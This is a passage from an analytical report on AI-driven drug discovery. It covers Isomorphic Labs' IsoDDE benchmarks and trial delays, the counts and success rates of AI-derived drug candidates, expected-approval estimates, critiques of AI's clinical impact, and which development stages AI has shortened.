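where d is each atom's error and N is the number of atoms. Squaring the errors makes large ones count heavily. Suppose a model places 24 atoms of a 30-atom drug within 0.5 ångströms but flips a ring, so that the other six are off by 5 ångströms. The RMSD is about 2.3, and the prediction fails. A correct prediction must also reproduce the distances between the drug and the surrounding protein atoms.

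The table shows Isomorphic's results, as reported in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, hardest category | Correct structures | 50% | 23.3% (AlphaFold 3) |
| 334 unfamiliar antibody complexes | Highly accurate structures | 39% | 17% (AlphaFold 3) |
| FEP+ 4, binding strength | Correlation with experiment | 0.85 | 0.78 (FEP+) |
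| OpenFE, binding strength | Correlation with experiment | 0.73 | 0.72 (FEP+) |
| CASP16, binding strength | Correlation with experiment | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best method) |
| Finding binding pockets | Precision–recall score, maximum 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 (P2Rank) |
| Finding hidden pockets | Precision–recall score, maximum 1 | 0.17 | 0.10 (P2Rank) |

The first result is the most impressive, because IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate on the kind of problem where AlphaFold 3 is weakest. But it still got half of those structures wrong, and a chemist working on a new target would not know in advance whether a given prediction was right.

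The binding results matter because IsoDDE doesn't need an experimental structure of the protein, while FEP+, Schrödinger's simulation software, usually does. If IsoDDE can match FEP+ without one, chemists could rank many more molecules and start work on targets whose structures nobody has determined. On the FEP+ 4 benchmark, IsoDDE's predictions account for roughly 72% of the variation in binding strength (0.85²), compared with 61% for FEP+. On the OpenFE benchmark, the two perform about equally.

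A high correlation doesn't guarantee small errors. A program that overestimated every molecule's binding strength tenfold could still rank the molecules perfectly. That ranking would be good enough to choose which molecules to make first, but not to set a dose.

CASP16 was a blind contest, in which entrants made predictions before they could see the answers. But it took place in 2024, so Isomorphic presumably ran IsoDDE on the problems after the answers were out.

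Isomorphic's favourite example of finding pockets is cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For about 15 years, researchers thought it had one main place for a drug to bind. Laboratory experiments then revealed a second, hidden pocket, and IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone. IsoDDE's low score for hidden pockets in the table suggests that it usually does much worse than this.

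### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside Isomorphic and its partners can run IsoDDE. Isomorphic published its results in a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), which contains little about how the system works. Outsiders can repeat the tests with AlphaFold 3 and other available programs, but they cannot check IsoDDE's scores.

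Independent scientists were still impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*, but added that "we know nothing of the details". His opinion carries weight because he develops open-source competitors to AlphaFold, but he was judging the reported results and had not tested the system.

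Scientists also disagreed about where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo of Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structures, so nobody could tell how much extra data had helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open-source model Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was making gains with public data. If Corso is right, competitors should be able to catch up.

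In July 2026, Aureka AI Research released an open model, OpenDDE, and said in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) that the model had reached the accuracy of Isomorphic's IsoDDE. The main evidence is that OpenDDE correctly predicted 66.4% of the antibody interfaces in a set of newly published structures, compared with 51.0% for the next best open model. But the group's own analysis of how performance grows with training shows a gap between OpenDDE and IsoDDE. The antibody results also provide little evidence about Isomorphic's claims for small molecules.

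Another problem is that OpenDDE often generated a correct structure but chose a worse one. The model produces several candidates for each complex and picks the one it rates highest. If it had always picked the best candidate, it would have scored 80.1% instead of 66.4%. *Pyrite* (2026) found a similar problem for drugs, where three public models' confidence scores ranked closely similar binding positions barely better than chance. Whether IsoDDE has the same weakness is unknown.

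### Billions raised and a first trial postponed

| Date | Money raised | What Isomorphic said about its first trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $600 million (March) | Hassabis expected it by the end of 2025 |
| July 2025 | | Colin Murdoch, then president, said the company was preparing for trials |
| January 2026 | | Hassabis expected it by the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | | Max Jaderberg, president, said the company was "gearing up" but gave no date |
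| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | |
| 17 November 2026 | $5 billion | Its programs were moving "towards clinical trials"; no date |

Isomorphic Labs missed its first deadline for starting a trial. Mugglehead's *AI-designed drugs near human trials as AlphaFold enters clinical phase* noted the delay when Jaderberg spoke in London in April. Hassabis had announced a new target date at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which Yicai reported. Murdoch's remark comes from Fortune's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions* (2025).

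By early December 2026, Isomorphic had not announced a trial and had less than four weeks left to meet the second deadline. Meeting it was still theoretically possible, because Britain had introduced a 14-day assessment route for Phase 1 trials in April and companies can apply to regulators without saying so publicly. But Isomorphic Labs (2026) did not repeat the deadline when it announced the $5 billion round in November, and spoke only of "setting the stage for clinical entry", so a start in 2027 looks more likely.

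*AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the two rounds in 2026 were the largest cash infusions in biotechnology that year. Huxiu reports that the second was also the largest single round in the industry's history, well above the $3 billion that the ageing research company Altos Labs raised in 2022.

pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) puts Isomorphic's estimated value at $50 billion. The company declined to confirm a figure, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Recursion, which already has drugs in trials, was worth about $1.9 billion on the stock market. On those figures, investors valued Isomorphic at about 26 times as much. They were presumably paying for its models, its people and its prospects, because there was no clinical evidence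 to pay for.

Isomorphic also has research deals with the large drugmakers Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and it added a cancer partnership with Merck (known as MSD outside North America) two days after announcing the November round. Merck will combine its own data with IsoDDE, according to *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026). That gives Isomorphic some of the private data that del Alamo asked about.

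### Why an excellent model can still be years from a medicine

Isomorphic told a UK parliamentary committee that the industry takes an average of six years to identify a target and find a potential drug for it, and that AI can reduce this to months (Isomorphic Labs, written evidence). Its own record doesn't yet support this. Insilico, using older software, took about 30 months from starting the rentosertib project to first testing the drug in people, while Isomorphic is five years old. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Isomorphic spent part of those five years building its models and hasn't disclosed when it began work on each drug.

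Even with a perfect structure model, the developers of the hypothetical kidney pill would have to test how the body handled it and whether it was toxic. Some toxicity comes from binding to the wrong proteins, which a structure model could help to predict, but much of it depends on how whole cells and organs respond over weeks or months. In its evidence to the committee, Isomorphic said better laboratory data "could one day" make it possible to predict toxicity by computer at the earliest stages of drug discovery. Until then, developers will have to rely heavily on laboratory and animal tests.

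Accurate binding predictions also wouldn't show whether the enzyme was the right target. Isomorphic is aware of this problem. It told the committee that drugs with support from human genetics are more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials, and asked for better access to genetic and cell data. It also plans to spend some of the new money on studying how diseases work.

Hassabis eventually wants to build a "virtual cell" that could predict a treatment's effects before anyone takes it, according to Lichtenberg's *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI* (2026). A reliable virtual cell would help drugmakers anticipate toxicity and choose targets, but none exists yet.

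If Isomorphic began its first trial in early 2027 and clinical testing took the typical seven years, the trials would end around 2034, near the end of the decade in which Hassabis suggested AI might cure all disease.

### The case for waiting

Isomorphic's slow start may be defensible given what Hassabis wants the company to do. "Success isn't just coming up with one medicine," he says on Isomorphic Labs' website. He wants a systematic way to design drugs for many diseases, and Lichtenberg reports a goal of "dozens of drugs each year". If that is the aim, improving the system first makes sense because every later drug would benefit. Isomorphic is also working on difficult targets, including mutated proteins in pancreatic, lung and colorectal cancer that drugmakers have long struggled to target.

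The history of the field gives this some support. Exscientia got DSP-1181 into human trials quickly, and its partner dropped the drug after Phase 1. Isomorphic would have learned little about what its best system could do from an early trial of a mediocre molecule.

But Isomorphic did not plan to wait this long. Hassabis twice set a date for the first trial, so at least part of the delay probably came from the work taking longer than he expected. Jaderberg has called it "humbling" to move from software to real laboratory work. Until a company tests a drug in patients, it also can't learn from its own results which of its predictions matter for their health.

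### Anthropic's and OpenAI's purchases

In 2026, developers of general-purpose AI models also began buying biotechnology companies. Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* describes three deals.

| Buyer | Company bought | Date | What Dogum reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coefficient Bio, an AI biotechnology start-up | April | Reportedly about $400 million in stock |
| Anthropic | Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy | Disclosed 27 October | Its programs became Anthropic's first in-house drug development |
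| OpenAI | Orchestra Bio | 20 October | Terms undisclosed |

According to Dogum, Anthropic wants to build tools and infrastructure that let AI agents take a more direct part in experiments and drug development. OpenAI wants agents to connect scientific findings with studies and with decisions about which drugs to develop. Both are therefore focusing on AI that can do or organize research, while Isomorphic relies mainly on specialized models of molecules, though it has begun using agents too.

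Mithril is the more unusual purchase because it makes Anthropic a drug developer as well as a supplier of software to drugmakers. That could make some customers wary of sharing their research with Anthropic, but the company will also learn firsthand how much its models help once a program reaches the stages that software can't skip. Mithril is only a one-person company, and none of these deals has yet produced clinical results.

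### How much money is going into the field

McKinsey put private investment in the field at $8.4 billion in 2025. This is the most useful baseline because McKinsey also provides a comparable figure for 2023. Other counts use different definitions and can be several times smaller, so mixing them would create false trends. There is no comparable total for 2026 yet, but Isomorphic's two rounds that year raised $7.1 billion, about 85% of McKinsey's 2025 total for the entire field.

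Investment also surged in China. AI drug companies there disclosed nearly 15.8 billion yuan (a little over $2 billion) in funding in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times the total for all of 2025, according to Huxiu's *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026). There were 57 deals, and the large ones accounted for nearly 60% of the money.

Isomorphic may be an exception to the trend among investors. Eluri (2026) reports in *Milestone Monday* that investors no longer want to back anything with an AI label and are moving toward companies with drugs already in trials. Enveda, which raised $311 million in September after early clinical results, is one such company.

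## How many AI-derived candidates there are and how often they succeed

Counts of AI-derived candidates in human trials ranged from 117 to about 175 in 2026. Neither the FDA's approval records nor the main US trial registry shows whether AI helped discover a drug, so anyone counting them must decide which companies to search and how much AI must have contributed to a drug's discovery for it to qualify.

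### Why the counts differ

Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented the lowest and best-documented count, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). They found 117 candidates from 63 companies that had entered trials by 1 December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2, so almost half were still in their first trials or had stopped before finishing them. Two of the seven authors report ties to drug companies.

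Completing a phase doesn't mean that the drug succeeded, as the eczema cream BEN-2293 showed in Phase 2.

Medspark, an industry news site cited by IntuitionLabs, counted more than 173 AI-designed programs in early 2026. The investment research firm Delphi Digital gives more than 170, and *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up*, an opinion article in MedCity News by the consultant Andrew Ryscavage, gives about 175. These totals may all come from the same list, so their similarity is weak evidence that they are right.

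One would expect the ASCO count to be higher than Medspark's, because "AI-enabled" is a broader label than "AI-designed". The few months between the counts explain some of the gap, and the unit of counting may explain more. Haque and colleagues counted drugs, while trackers that count programs may count the same drug once for each disease. Trackers may also differ on whether to include large drugmakers, Chinese companies and drugs designed mainly by physics-based simulation.

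Medspark's growth figure is less credible than its total. It reported roughly sevenfold growth in little more than two years, from about two dozen programs in late 2023. But *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered trials since 2015. Of those, 67 were still in trials in 2023, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The "two dozen" may be a confused reference to the 24 molecules that had completed Phase 1 by then. Growth from 67 to 173 would be about 2.6-fold, though the two counts use different definitions.

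### The named candidates

A tracker can list one AI drug in Phase 3 or several, depending on what it counts as an AI drug. If AI must have both found the target and generated the molecule, rentosertib is the only drug in the table below that qualifies. IntuitionLabs' table also includes GB-0895 but omits zasocitinib, intismeran and MDR-001. MDR-001, a weight-loss pill from the Chinese company MindRank, entered Phase 3 in China in December 2025, according to Yicai's *AI制药为何仍不能颠覆药物研发？* (2026).

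Drugs with trials in several phases cause further confusion. IntuitionLabs lists zovegalisib, a breast cancer drug from the US company Relay Therapeutics, as "Phase 1/pivotal-track", but Relay began a Phase 3 trial of it in 2025.

In the table, a date in brackets marks a stage last reported before the autumn.

| Candidate and developer | Disease | Main use of AI or computation | Stage by early December 2026 |
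|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Molecule, mostly through simulation | FDA review |
| Intismeran, Moderna and Merck | Melanoma | Choice of neoantigens for each patient | Phase 3, met its endpoints |
| Rentosertib, Insilico | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Target and molecule | Phase 3 |
| GB-0895, Generate | Severe asthma | Optimization of an antibody | Phase 3 |
| MDR-001, MindRank | Obesity | Molecule | Phase 3 (July) |
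| Zovegalisib, Relay | Breast cancer with a PI3Kα mutation | Molecule, using simulations of how the protein moves | Phase 3 (July) |
| REC-4881, Recursion | Familial adenomatous polyposis | Match between an existing drug and a disease | Phase 1b/2; Phase 3 planned for 2027 |
| REC-617, Recursion | Advanced solid tumours | Molecule | Phase 1/2 (July) |
| ISM6331, Insilico | Mesothelioma | Molecule | Phase 1 (July) |
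| SGR-1505, Schrödinger | B-cell lymphoma | Molecule, mostly through simulation | Phase 1 (July) |
| IAM1363, Iambic | Cancers with altered HER2 | Molecule | Phase 1/1b (July) |
| ABS-101, Absci | Inflammatory bowel disease | Design of an antibody | Phase 1; Absci has sought a partner since November 2025 |

Six of these candidates are in Phase 3 or beyond, far fewer than the 15 to 20 that Delphi Digital expected to reach pivotal trials during 2026. The table lists only some candidates, so the forecast could still be right, but most of the late-stage candidates it leaves out would then have to be little known.

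The early results for the cancer drugs are modest and hard to interpret without comparison groups. Tumours shrank substantially in five of 18 patients on IAM1363 (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 53%). Across all doses, 22% of patients on SGR-1505 responded. Patients on zovegalisib went a median of 11 months before their cancer grew or they died, and the Phase 3 trial should show whether existing treatments do as well.

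Absci's ABS-101 stayed in the blood longer than earlier antibodies against the same target, as its designers intended, but the company decided not to pay for further trials itself. Schrödinger stopped another of its cancer drugs, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two patients in a Phase 1 trial died from causes related to treatment.

### The 2024 study of success rates

Nearly every claim about how often AI-discovered drugs succeed goes back to Jayatunga and colleagues, who examined the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechnology companies, those built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, their broad definition covered small molecules, antibodies and vaccines discovered with AI, drugs aimed at targets found with AI, and existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases.

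The abstract reports success rates of 80–90% in Phase 1 and about 40% in Phase 2. It gives no confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them from the raw numbers.

| Phase | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | All drugs (Chancellor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68–97% | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 28.0% |

The Phase 2 interval is too wide to be of much use. If the true success rate were 12%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about one time in 40. If it were 74%, they would produce four or fewer about as rarely. Even at the ordinary rate of 28%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time.

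This also explains why people interpret the same result differently. Jayatunga and colleagues called 40% comparable to historical averages. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reported that PitchBook, a financial data company, compared it with an industry average of 29% and saw an improvement. PitchBook's benchmark is closer to Chancellor's, but both interpretations are uncertain because they rest on only ten results.

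The Phase 1 result is stronger. At Chancellor's rate, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen by luck about once in 20,000 tries. At the FDA guide's much higher rate of 70%, that would happen about once in 25 tries. Something probably set these drugs apart, though it may not have been the quality of AI's designs.

One possible explanation is that many of the candidates were already known to be fairly safe, because repurposed drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020, according to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*. Andreas Bender, a specialist in computational drug discovery, and colleagues raise the related objection that most AI-derived programs use established biology and chemistry, which makes problems with safety or with how the body handles the drug less likely. The table of candidates supports this view, since companies had already shown in patients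 that drugs could work through the targets of zasocitinib, GB-0895, MDR-001 and zovegalisib.

The type of company may also matter. A young company that depends on one or two drugs has a strong reason to move them into Phase 2, while a large drugmaker can drop a mediocre candidate and turn to another. That would raise the Phase 1 success rate of AI-native companies even if their drugs were no better.

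### What counts as a success

The study's abstract doesn't define success, and with so few drugs the definition could change the result. Chancellor counted a program as passing a phase if it moved on to the next. A researcher could instead count a drug as successful if its trial met the primary endpoint.

BEN-2293 and REC-994 succeeded in Phase 2 by that second standard because their primary endpoints were safety and tolerability, but neither helped patients in the end. Reclassifying two of the ten Phase 2 drugs would change the success rate from 40% to either 20% or 60%.

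The same problem arises in Phase 1. DSP-1181 had a favourable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, yet Sumitomo dropped it. ABS-101 also performed roughly as designed before its developer stopped funding it.

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the outcomes in the 2024 study came from company announcements rather than independent registries. This probably raised the success rates, because companies announce successes more readily than failures. Jayatunga and colleagues were researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises drug companies, including on AI, and so has an interest in the field's success. However, they did report the unimpressive Phase 2 result and warn that the sample was small.

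*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the most common interpretation of the two rates, which is that AI has become good at designing molecules that do well in Phase 1 but has not made it much easier to predict which targets will matter in Phase 2. The failures of BEN-2293, VRG50635 and REC-994 fit this interpretation. PitchBook suggested instead that the high Phase 1 rate might reflect better choice of targets. That is possible, since some targets are dangerous to block, but better targets should have improved Phase 2 results more clearly.

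### What later data show

The later evidence mostly adds candidates rather than results. Haque and colleagues reported how many candidates had completed each phase, not how many had passed. In the 2024 study, Jayatunga and colleagues had Phase 2 results for ten drugs by December 2023, but two years later Haque and colleagues counted only eight that had completed Phase 2. The two groups must have used different rules, perhaps for repurposed drugs or for trials that ended early, so the difference between their counts doesn't show what happened in between.

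The 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on rentosertib described Phase 2 failure rates as similar for AI-discovered drugs and others, even though the paper was about an AI company's own drug. But later statements about success rates often add no new evidence. PitchBook's figures, for example, match those of the 2024 study, including the total of ten completed Phase 2 trials.

Results have been better in Phase 3, where the only two candidates in the table with results, zasocitinib and intismeran, both met their main goals. This is encouraging but could easily be luck, since two candidates that each had the usual 55% chance of success would both succeed about 30% of the time. It is also unclear how much of either success is due to AI.

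### How many approvals to expect

Suppose that the 117 candidates in the ASCO count are no better or worse than other drugs. Multiplying Chancellor's pass rates for the three phases and the FDA's review gives each candidate's chance of approval from the start of Phase 1:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

117 × 0.067 ≈ 7.8

About eight of them would eventually win approval. The 2024 study has no rates for Phase 3 or FDA review, so a more favourable calculation replaces only the first two numbers:

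0.875 × 0.400 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.177

117 × 0.177 ≈ 20.7

That gives about 21 approvals. Using the two ends of the Phase 2 confidence interval gives a range of 6 to 38.

These totals are for the end of the process, which most of the candidates are many years from reaching. A successful drug takes an average of 10.5 years from Phase 1 to approval, according to ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024). At that pace, a drug approved in November 2026 would have entered trials around May 2016, more than three years before DSP-1181 did.

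Some drugs are approved faster than average, so some approvals could already have come through. Estimating how many requires two assumptions. The first is that successful drugs take between 6 and 15 years, spread evenly, which gives the average of 10.5. The second is the set of entry dates below, which matches the 75 candidates that had entered trials by 2023 and the 117 by late 2025. The dates are only an illustration, because the split within those periods is a guess and the two counts used different rules.

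| Entered trials | Candidates | Average time since entry | Share of eventual approvals expected by end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 5 | 9.9 years | 43% |
| 2019–2020 | 12 | 6.9 years | 10% |
| 2021–2023 | 58 | 4.4 years | 0% |
| 2024–2025 | 42 | 1.9 years | 0% |

Multiplying each group by its share and adding the results gives 3.4. The 117 candidates have therefore had about as much opportunity to win approval as 3.4 drugs whose trials and reviews were over. At a 6.7% chance each, the expected number of approvals is about 0.2.

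The average wait may be shorter than ITIF's figure. It would be about eight years if drugs typically spend seven years in human testing and about one in review. The table below shows the calculation repeated with waits spread evenly from 5 to 11 years.

| Pass rates used | Eventual approvals from 117 | By November 2026, 10.5-year average | By November 2026, 8-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 7.8 | 0.2 (80% chance of none) | 0.6 (54% chance of none) |
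| 2024 study for Phases 1 and 2 | 20.7 | 0.6 (55% chance of none) | 1.6 (20% chance of none) |

Ordinary drugs of the same age would therefore most likely have had no approvals either. Ryscavage makes the same point without calculating it, writing that having no approvals this early "matches traditional drug discovery". Using 175 candidates instead of 117, with the same spread of ages, would raise every figure by half, but zero approvals would still be the most likely result assuming ordinary pass rates and the longer wait.

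Only the bottom right figure makes the lack of approvals even slightly surprising. If AI-derived drugs passed Phase 1 and Phase 2 at the rates in the 2024 study and also moved through trials fairly quickly, there would probably have been an approval by now. The lack of one is mild evidence that they didn't do both.

The calculation favors the skeptics by including repurposed drugs, although the claim of no approvals concerns only AI-designed ones. If DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug in trials, none of the candidates from 2015–2018 should count, and removing them cuts the expected number of approvals in the slowest case from 0.2 to less than 0.1. If repurposed drugs do count, their approvals should too, including Igalmi's in 2022 if BioXcel's account of its discovery is accurate.

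On these assumptions, the average candidate entered trials in late 2022, so approvals of these candidates would centre on about 2033. Haque and colleagues found that the median company took 6.5 years from its founding to enter Phase 1. A company founded in 2015 that followed the averages would get its first approval around 2032.

### The *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* perspective

A 2026 perspective by Bender and colleagues in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". David Shaywitz, a co-author, explains the argument in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). Another co-author, Jack Scannell, is known for "Eroom's law", the observation that for decades drugmakers got fewer and fewer new drugs per research dollar.

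The perspective's central claim is that companies apply AI mostly to the wrong part of the problem, and this claim doesn't rest on the lack of approvals. Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates across drug development, and found that raising the success rate in clinical trials, particularly around Phase 2, helped most. Yet much of the work on AI concerns finding molecules that bind to a target, because data for that task are plentiful.

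Chancellor's rates show why Phase 2 matters so much. For every approved drug, about seven candidates have to go into Phase 2:

1 / (0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918) ≈ 7.1

A better Phase 1 pass rate doesn't change the number of Phase 2 trials per approved drug, because sending more candidates into Phase 2 increases trials and approvals in proportion. Raising the Phase 2 pass rate from 28% to 40% would reduce that number to about five, and would spare patients and companies two failed trials for each new drug.

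Bender and colleagues also distinguish between a ligand, which is any molecule that binds to a protein, and a drug. Public databases contain more than a million bioactive ligands, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. A program that produces ligands faster may therefore do little to increase the supply of drugs.

They attribute the gap to available data that often predict poorly what will happen in patients. An experiment may measure how one type of cell responds to one dose in one laboratory. The result may not hold in another laboratory, let alone in a person. Collecting more of the same data makes the measurement more precise without making it more relevant. They recommend starting with the decisions that matter most, such as whether to take a drug into Phase 2, and then finding out which measurements predict the outcome.

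Ryscavage cites some independent support for this concern. In 2025, researchers reported in *Nature Methods* that large models trained on cell data predicted a cell's response to an unfamiliar change no better than a simple average of earlier responses. Newer models may do better.

### Replies to the perspective

One explanation for the lack of approvals is that drug development is slow and AI needs more time, and the expected-approvals calculation supports it. Bender and colleagues answer that many of AI's advocates had promised to shorten the timelines, as Primack and Rychlewski report. That is a fair criticism of the promises, but it doesn't show that the drugs now in trials will fail.

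Robert Nelsen, a biotechnology investor at Arch Venture Partners, was more optimistic. He told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once researchers had more data on cells and populations, and he also wanted regulatory reform. He thus accepted much of the perspective's diagnosis, since his prediction depends on data that don't yet exist. Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about drug discovery, doubts that researchers even know how to clean and organize the data they already have.

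Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital pointed out that the largest costs are in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. He feared that AI would help mainly with easier tasks, such as statistics and writing documents for the FDA, leaving the hard work of opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients.

Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, reached a conclusion close to the perspective's in a separate essay that Shaywitz discusses. She expects AI to transform medicine eventually but, like Ricks and Narasimhan, thinks too much of human biology is still unknown. Her evidence includes the industry's crowding around familiar targets. About a quarter of the drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Koller's company studies disease biology, so her argument favours its approach, but the crowding is industry-wide.

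She thinks researchers could build models of particular diseases without first having a complete model of the body, and use measurements that show early whether a drug is working. Shaywitz, who once worked on such measurements at Merck, agrees but warns that it takes years to show that an early signal predicts a later benefit. A company that pays for that work also has trouble profiting from it, because its competitors can use the same measurement.

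Delphi Digital defends AI on different grounds, arguing that it can be valuable without raising success rates. If it makes each candidate cheaper to produce, companies can afford to test more of them. But the later trials don't get cheaper, and at ordinary pass rates each additional approval would still require about seven more Phase 2 trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the investor Bruce Booth, a self-described believer in AI for biology, expects an abundance of new candidates to worsen the industry's productivity in the near term.

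## Which parts of drug development AI has shortened

AI has shortened discovery, the work between choosing a target and settling on a molecule, and this is making new candidates cheaper to produce. There is much less evidence that AI has shortened animal testing, human trials or the FDA's review, which take up most of the development time.

The table splits a 12-year program into four stages. The lengths of the last three stages come from a 2010 model of drug development used in Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Koller in her company's newsletter. Discovery gets the remaining three years, which fits Novartis's average of about four years before human trials. Santoro estimates that discovery alone takes four to six years.

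| Stage | Typical length | Evidence that AI saves time | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 years | Some companies report finishing in about 18 months | Companies |
| Animal tests and other preparation for trials | 1 year | Little beyond estimates | insitro |
| Trials in people | 6.5 years | Faster paperwork; projections of shorter trials | Companies and consultants |
| Application, FDA review and launch | 1.5 years | No measured saving | None |

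### Discovery

Insilico reports that it went from target to candidate in 18 months, and Santoro puts the cost at roughly $2.6 million. He also reports that Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than 100 candidates, whereas older methods screened libraries of millions.

Making fewer compounds doesn't reduce the time by the same proportion. Recursion's figures are 330 compounds instead of 2,500 and 18 months instead of four years, which is 87% fewer compounds but only about 62% less time. Chemists still have to make and test the remaining compounds, and some tests take as long as before.

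These claims are believable, since several companies using different methods report similar savings. But companies choose which programs to publicize, and they compare their best results with an industry average. They also measure from different starting points. A fairer test would be to give the same target to one team with AI and another without it, but no company appears to have published such a test.

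Independent evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental protein structures at rates 45–49% higher than comparable peers. The study measured structures rather than drugs, and the most productive laboratories may have been the first to adopt AlphaFold. Haque and colleagues reported a median of 6.5 years from a company's founding to its first trial, a less favorable figure because it includes the time spent building software and choosing targets.

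### Animal tests, recruitment and paperwork

AI has done little so far to shorten the year of animal tests and preparation. Deep Phenotype assumes it could save 10–25% of that year, or one to three months. The FDA expects a larger saving from a change that doesn't involve AI. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first human trial requires. This estimate presumably applies to companies that had been preparing far more data than they needed.

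Recruitment is a better opportunity for AI, because slow enrolment is the leading cause of late trials. Average recruitment time rose from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to 18 months in 2016–2019, according to Deep Phenotype. Those figures predate most of today's AI tools, but Roland found that trials and the gaps between them grew longer in 2025, which suggests that AI had not yet reversed the trend.

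Software vendors often claim that AI will cut trial timelines by 30–50%. OpenAI cites a lower McKinsey estimate of over 20%. Both figures are projections from businesses that sell AI or advice about it.

David Altshuler, Vertex's chief scientific officer, described smaller gains in BioCentury's *Beating the odds by sticking to the serial strategy*. AI helps Vertex find suitable patients and fill in the forms for a trial's sites, which may number 200. People still check the result, and he said the work was "not going from eight hours to five minutes".

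Pfizer's Boshoff said in December 2026 that the company uses AI "for everything". Newsroom America's examples are drafting documents and summarizing thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where Pfizer sells drugs. This shows how widely Pfizer uses AI, but not how much sooner its drugs will arrive. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a much larger saving than Altshuler's.

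Even if the 89% figure is accurate, it could have little effect on the overall schedule. Faster writing brings a drug to market sooner only if the next step can't start until the document is finished. After the last patient's final visit, for example, companies take a median of about 37 days to clean and lock the trial data. Cutting that by 89% would save about 33 days in a 12-year program. Speeding up a report that staff write while patients are still taking their pills may save no time.

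The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI. Most of that improvement came before modern AI, after Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The FDA now has an AI tool called Elsa that helps staff write and summarize reports. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Elsa's main champion, commissioner Marty Makary, has left the agency. Even if Elsa works well, it can't cut more than a few months from a ten-month review.

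### How much AI could save after discovery

Deep Phenotype estimates how much time AI could remove between the choice of a candidate and the drug's launch:

| Part of the process | Months | Share AI could remove | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests and preparation | 12 | 10–25% | 1.2–3.0 |
| Running trials: opening sites, recruiting, cleaning data | 26 | 40–60% | 10.4–15.6 |
| Treating and following patients | 54 | 0% | 0 |
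| Regulatory review | 16 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11–17% | 11.6–18.6 |

This is insitro's own estimate, and the company benefits if investors think understanding disease matters more than speed. But its assumption about running trials favors AI, since the top of its range exceeds what vendors claim. If following patients took 40% of the total instead of half, the saving would rise to roughly 15–23%.

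### Faster discovery compared with better results in Phase 2

If AI halved the three years of discovery in the 12-year program, the program would take 10.5 years. With five years of discovery, it would take 14 years, and halving discovery would shorten it to 11.5.

Adding Deep Phenotype's later savings to the 12-year case would remove another 12 to 19 months, so the drug would arrive after 9 to 9.5 years. That is a substantial improvement, but still longer than the eight years Narasimhan hopes for.

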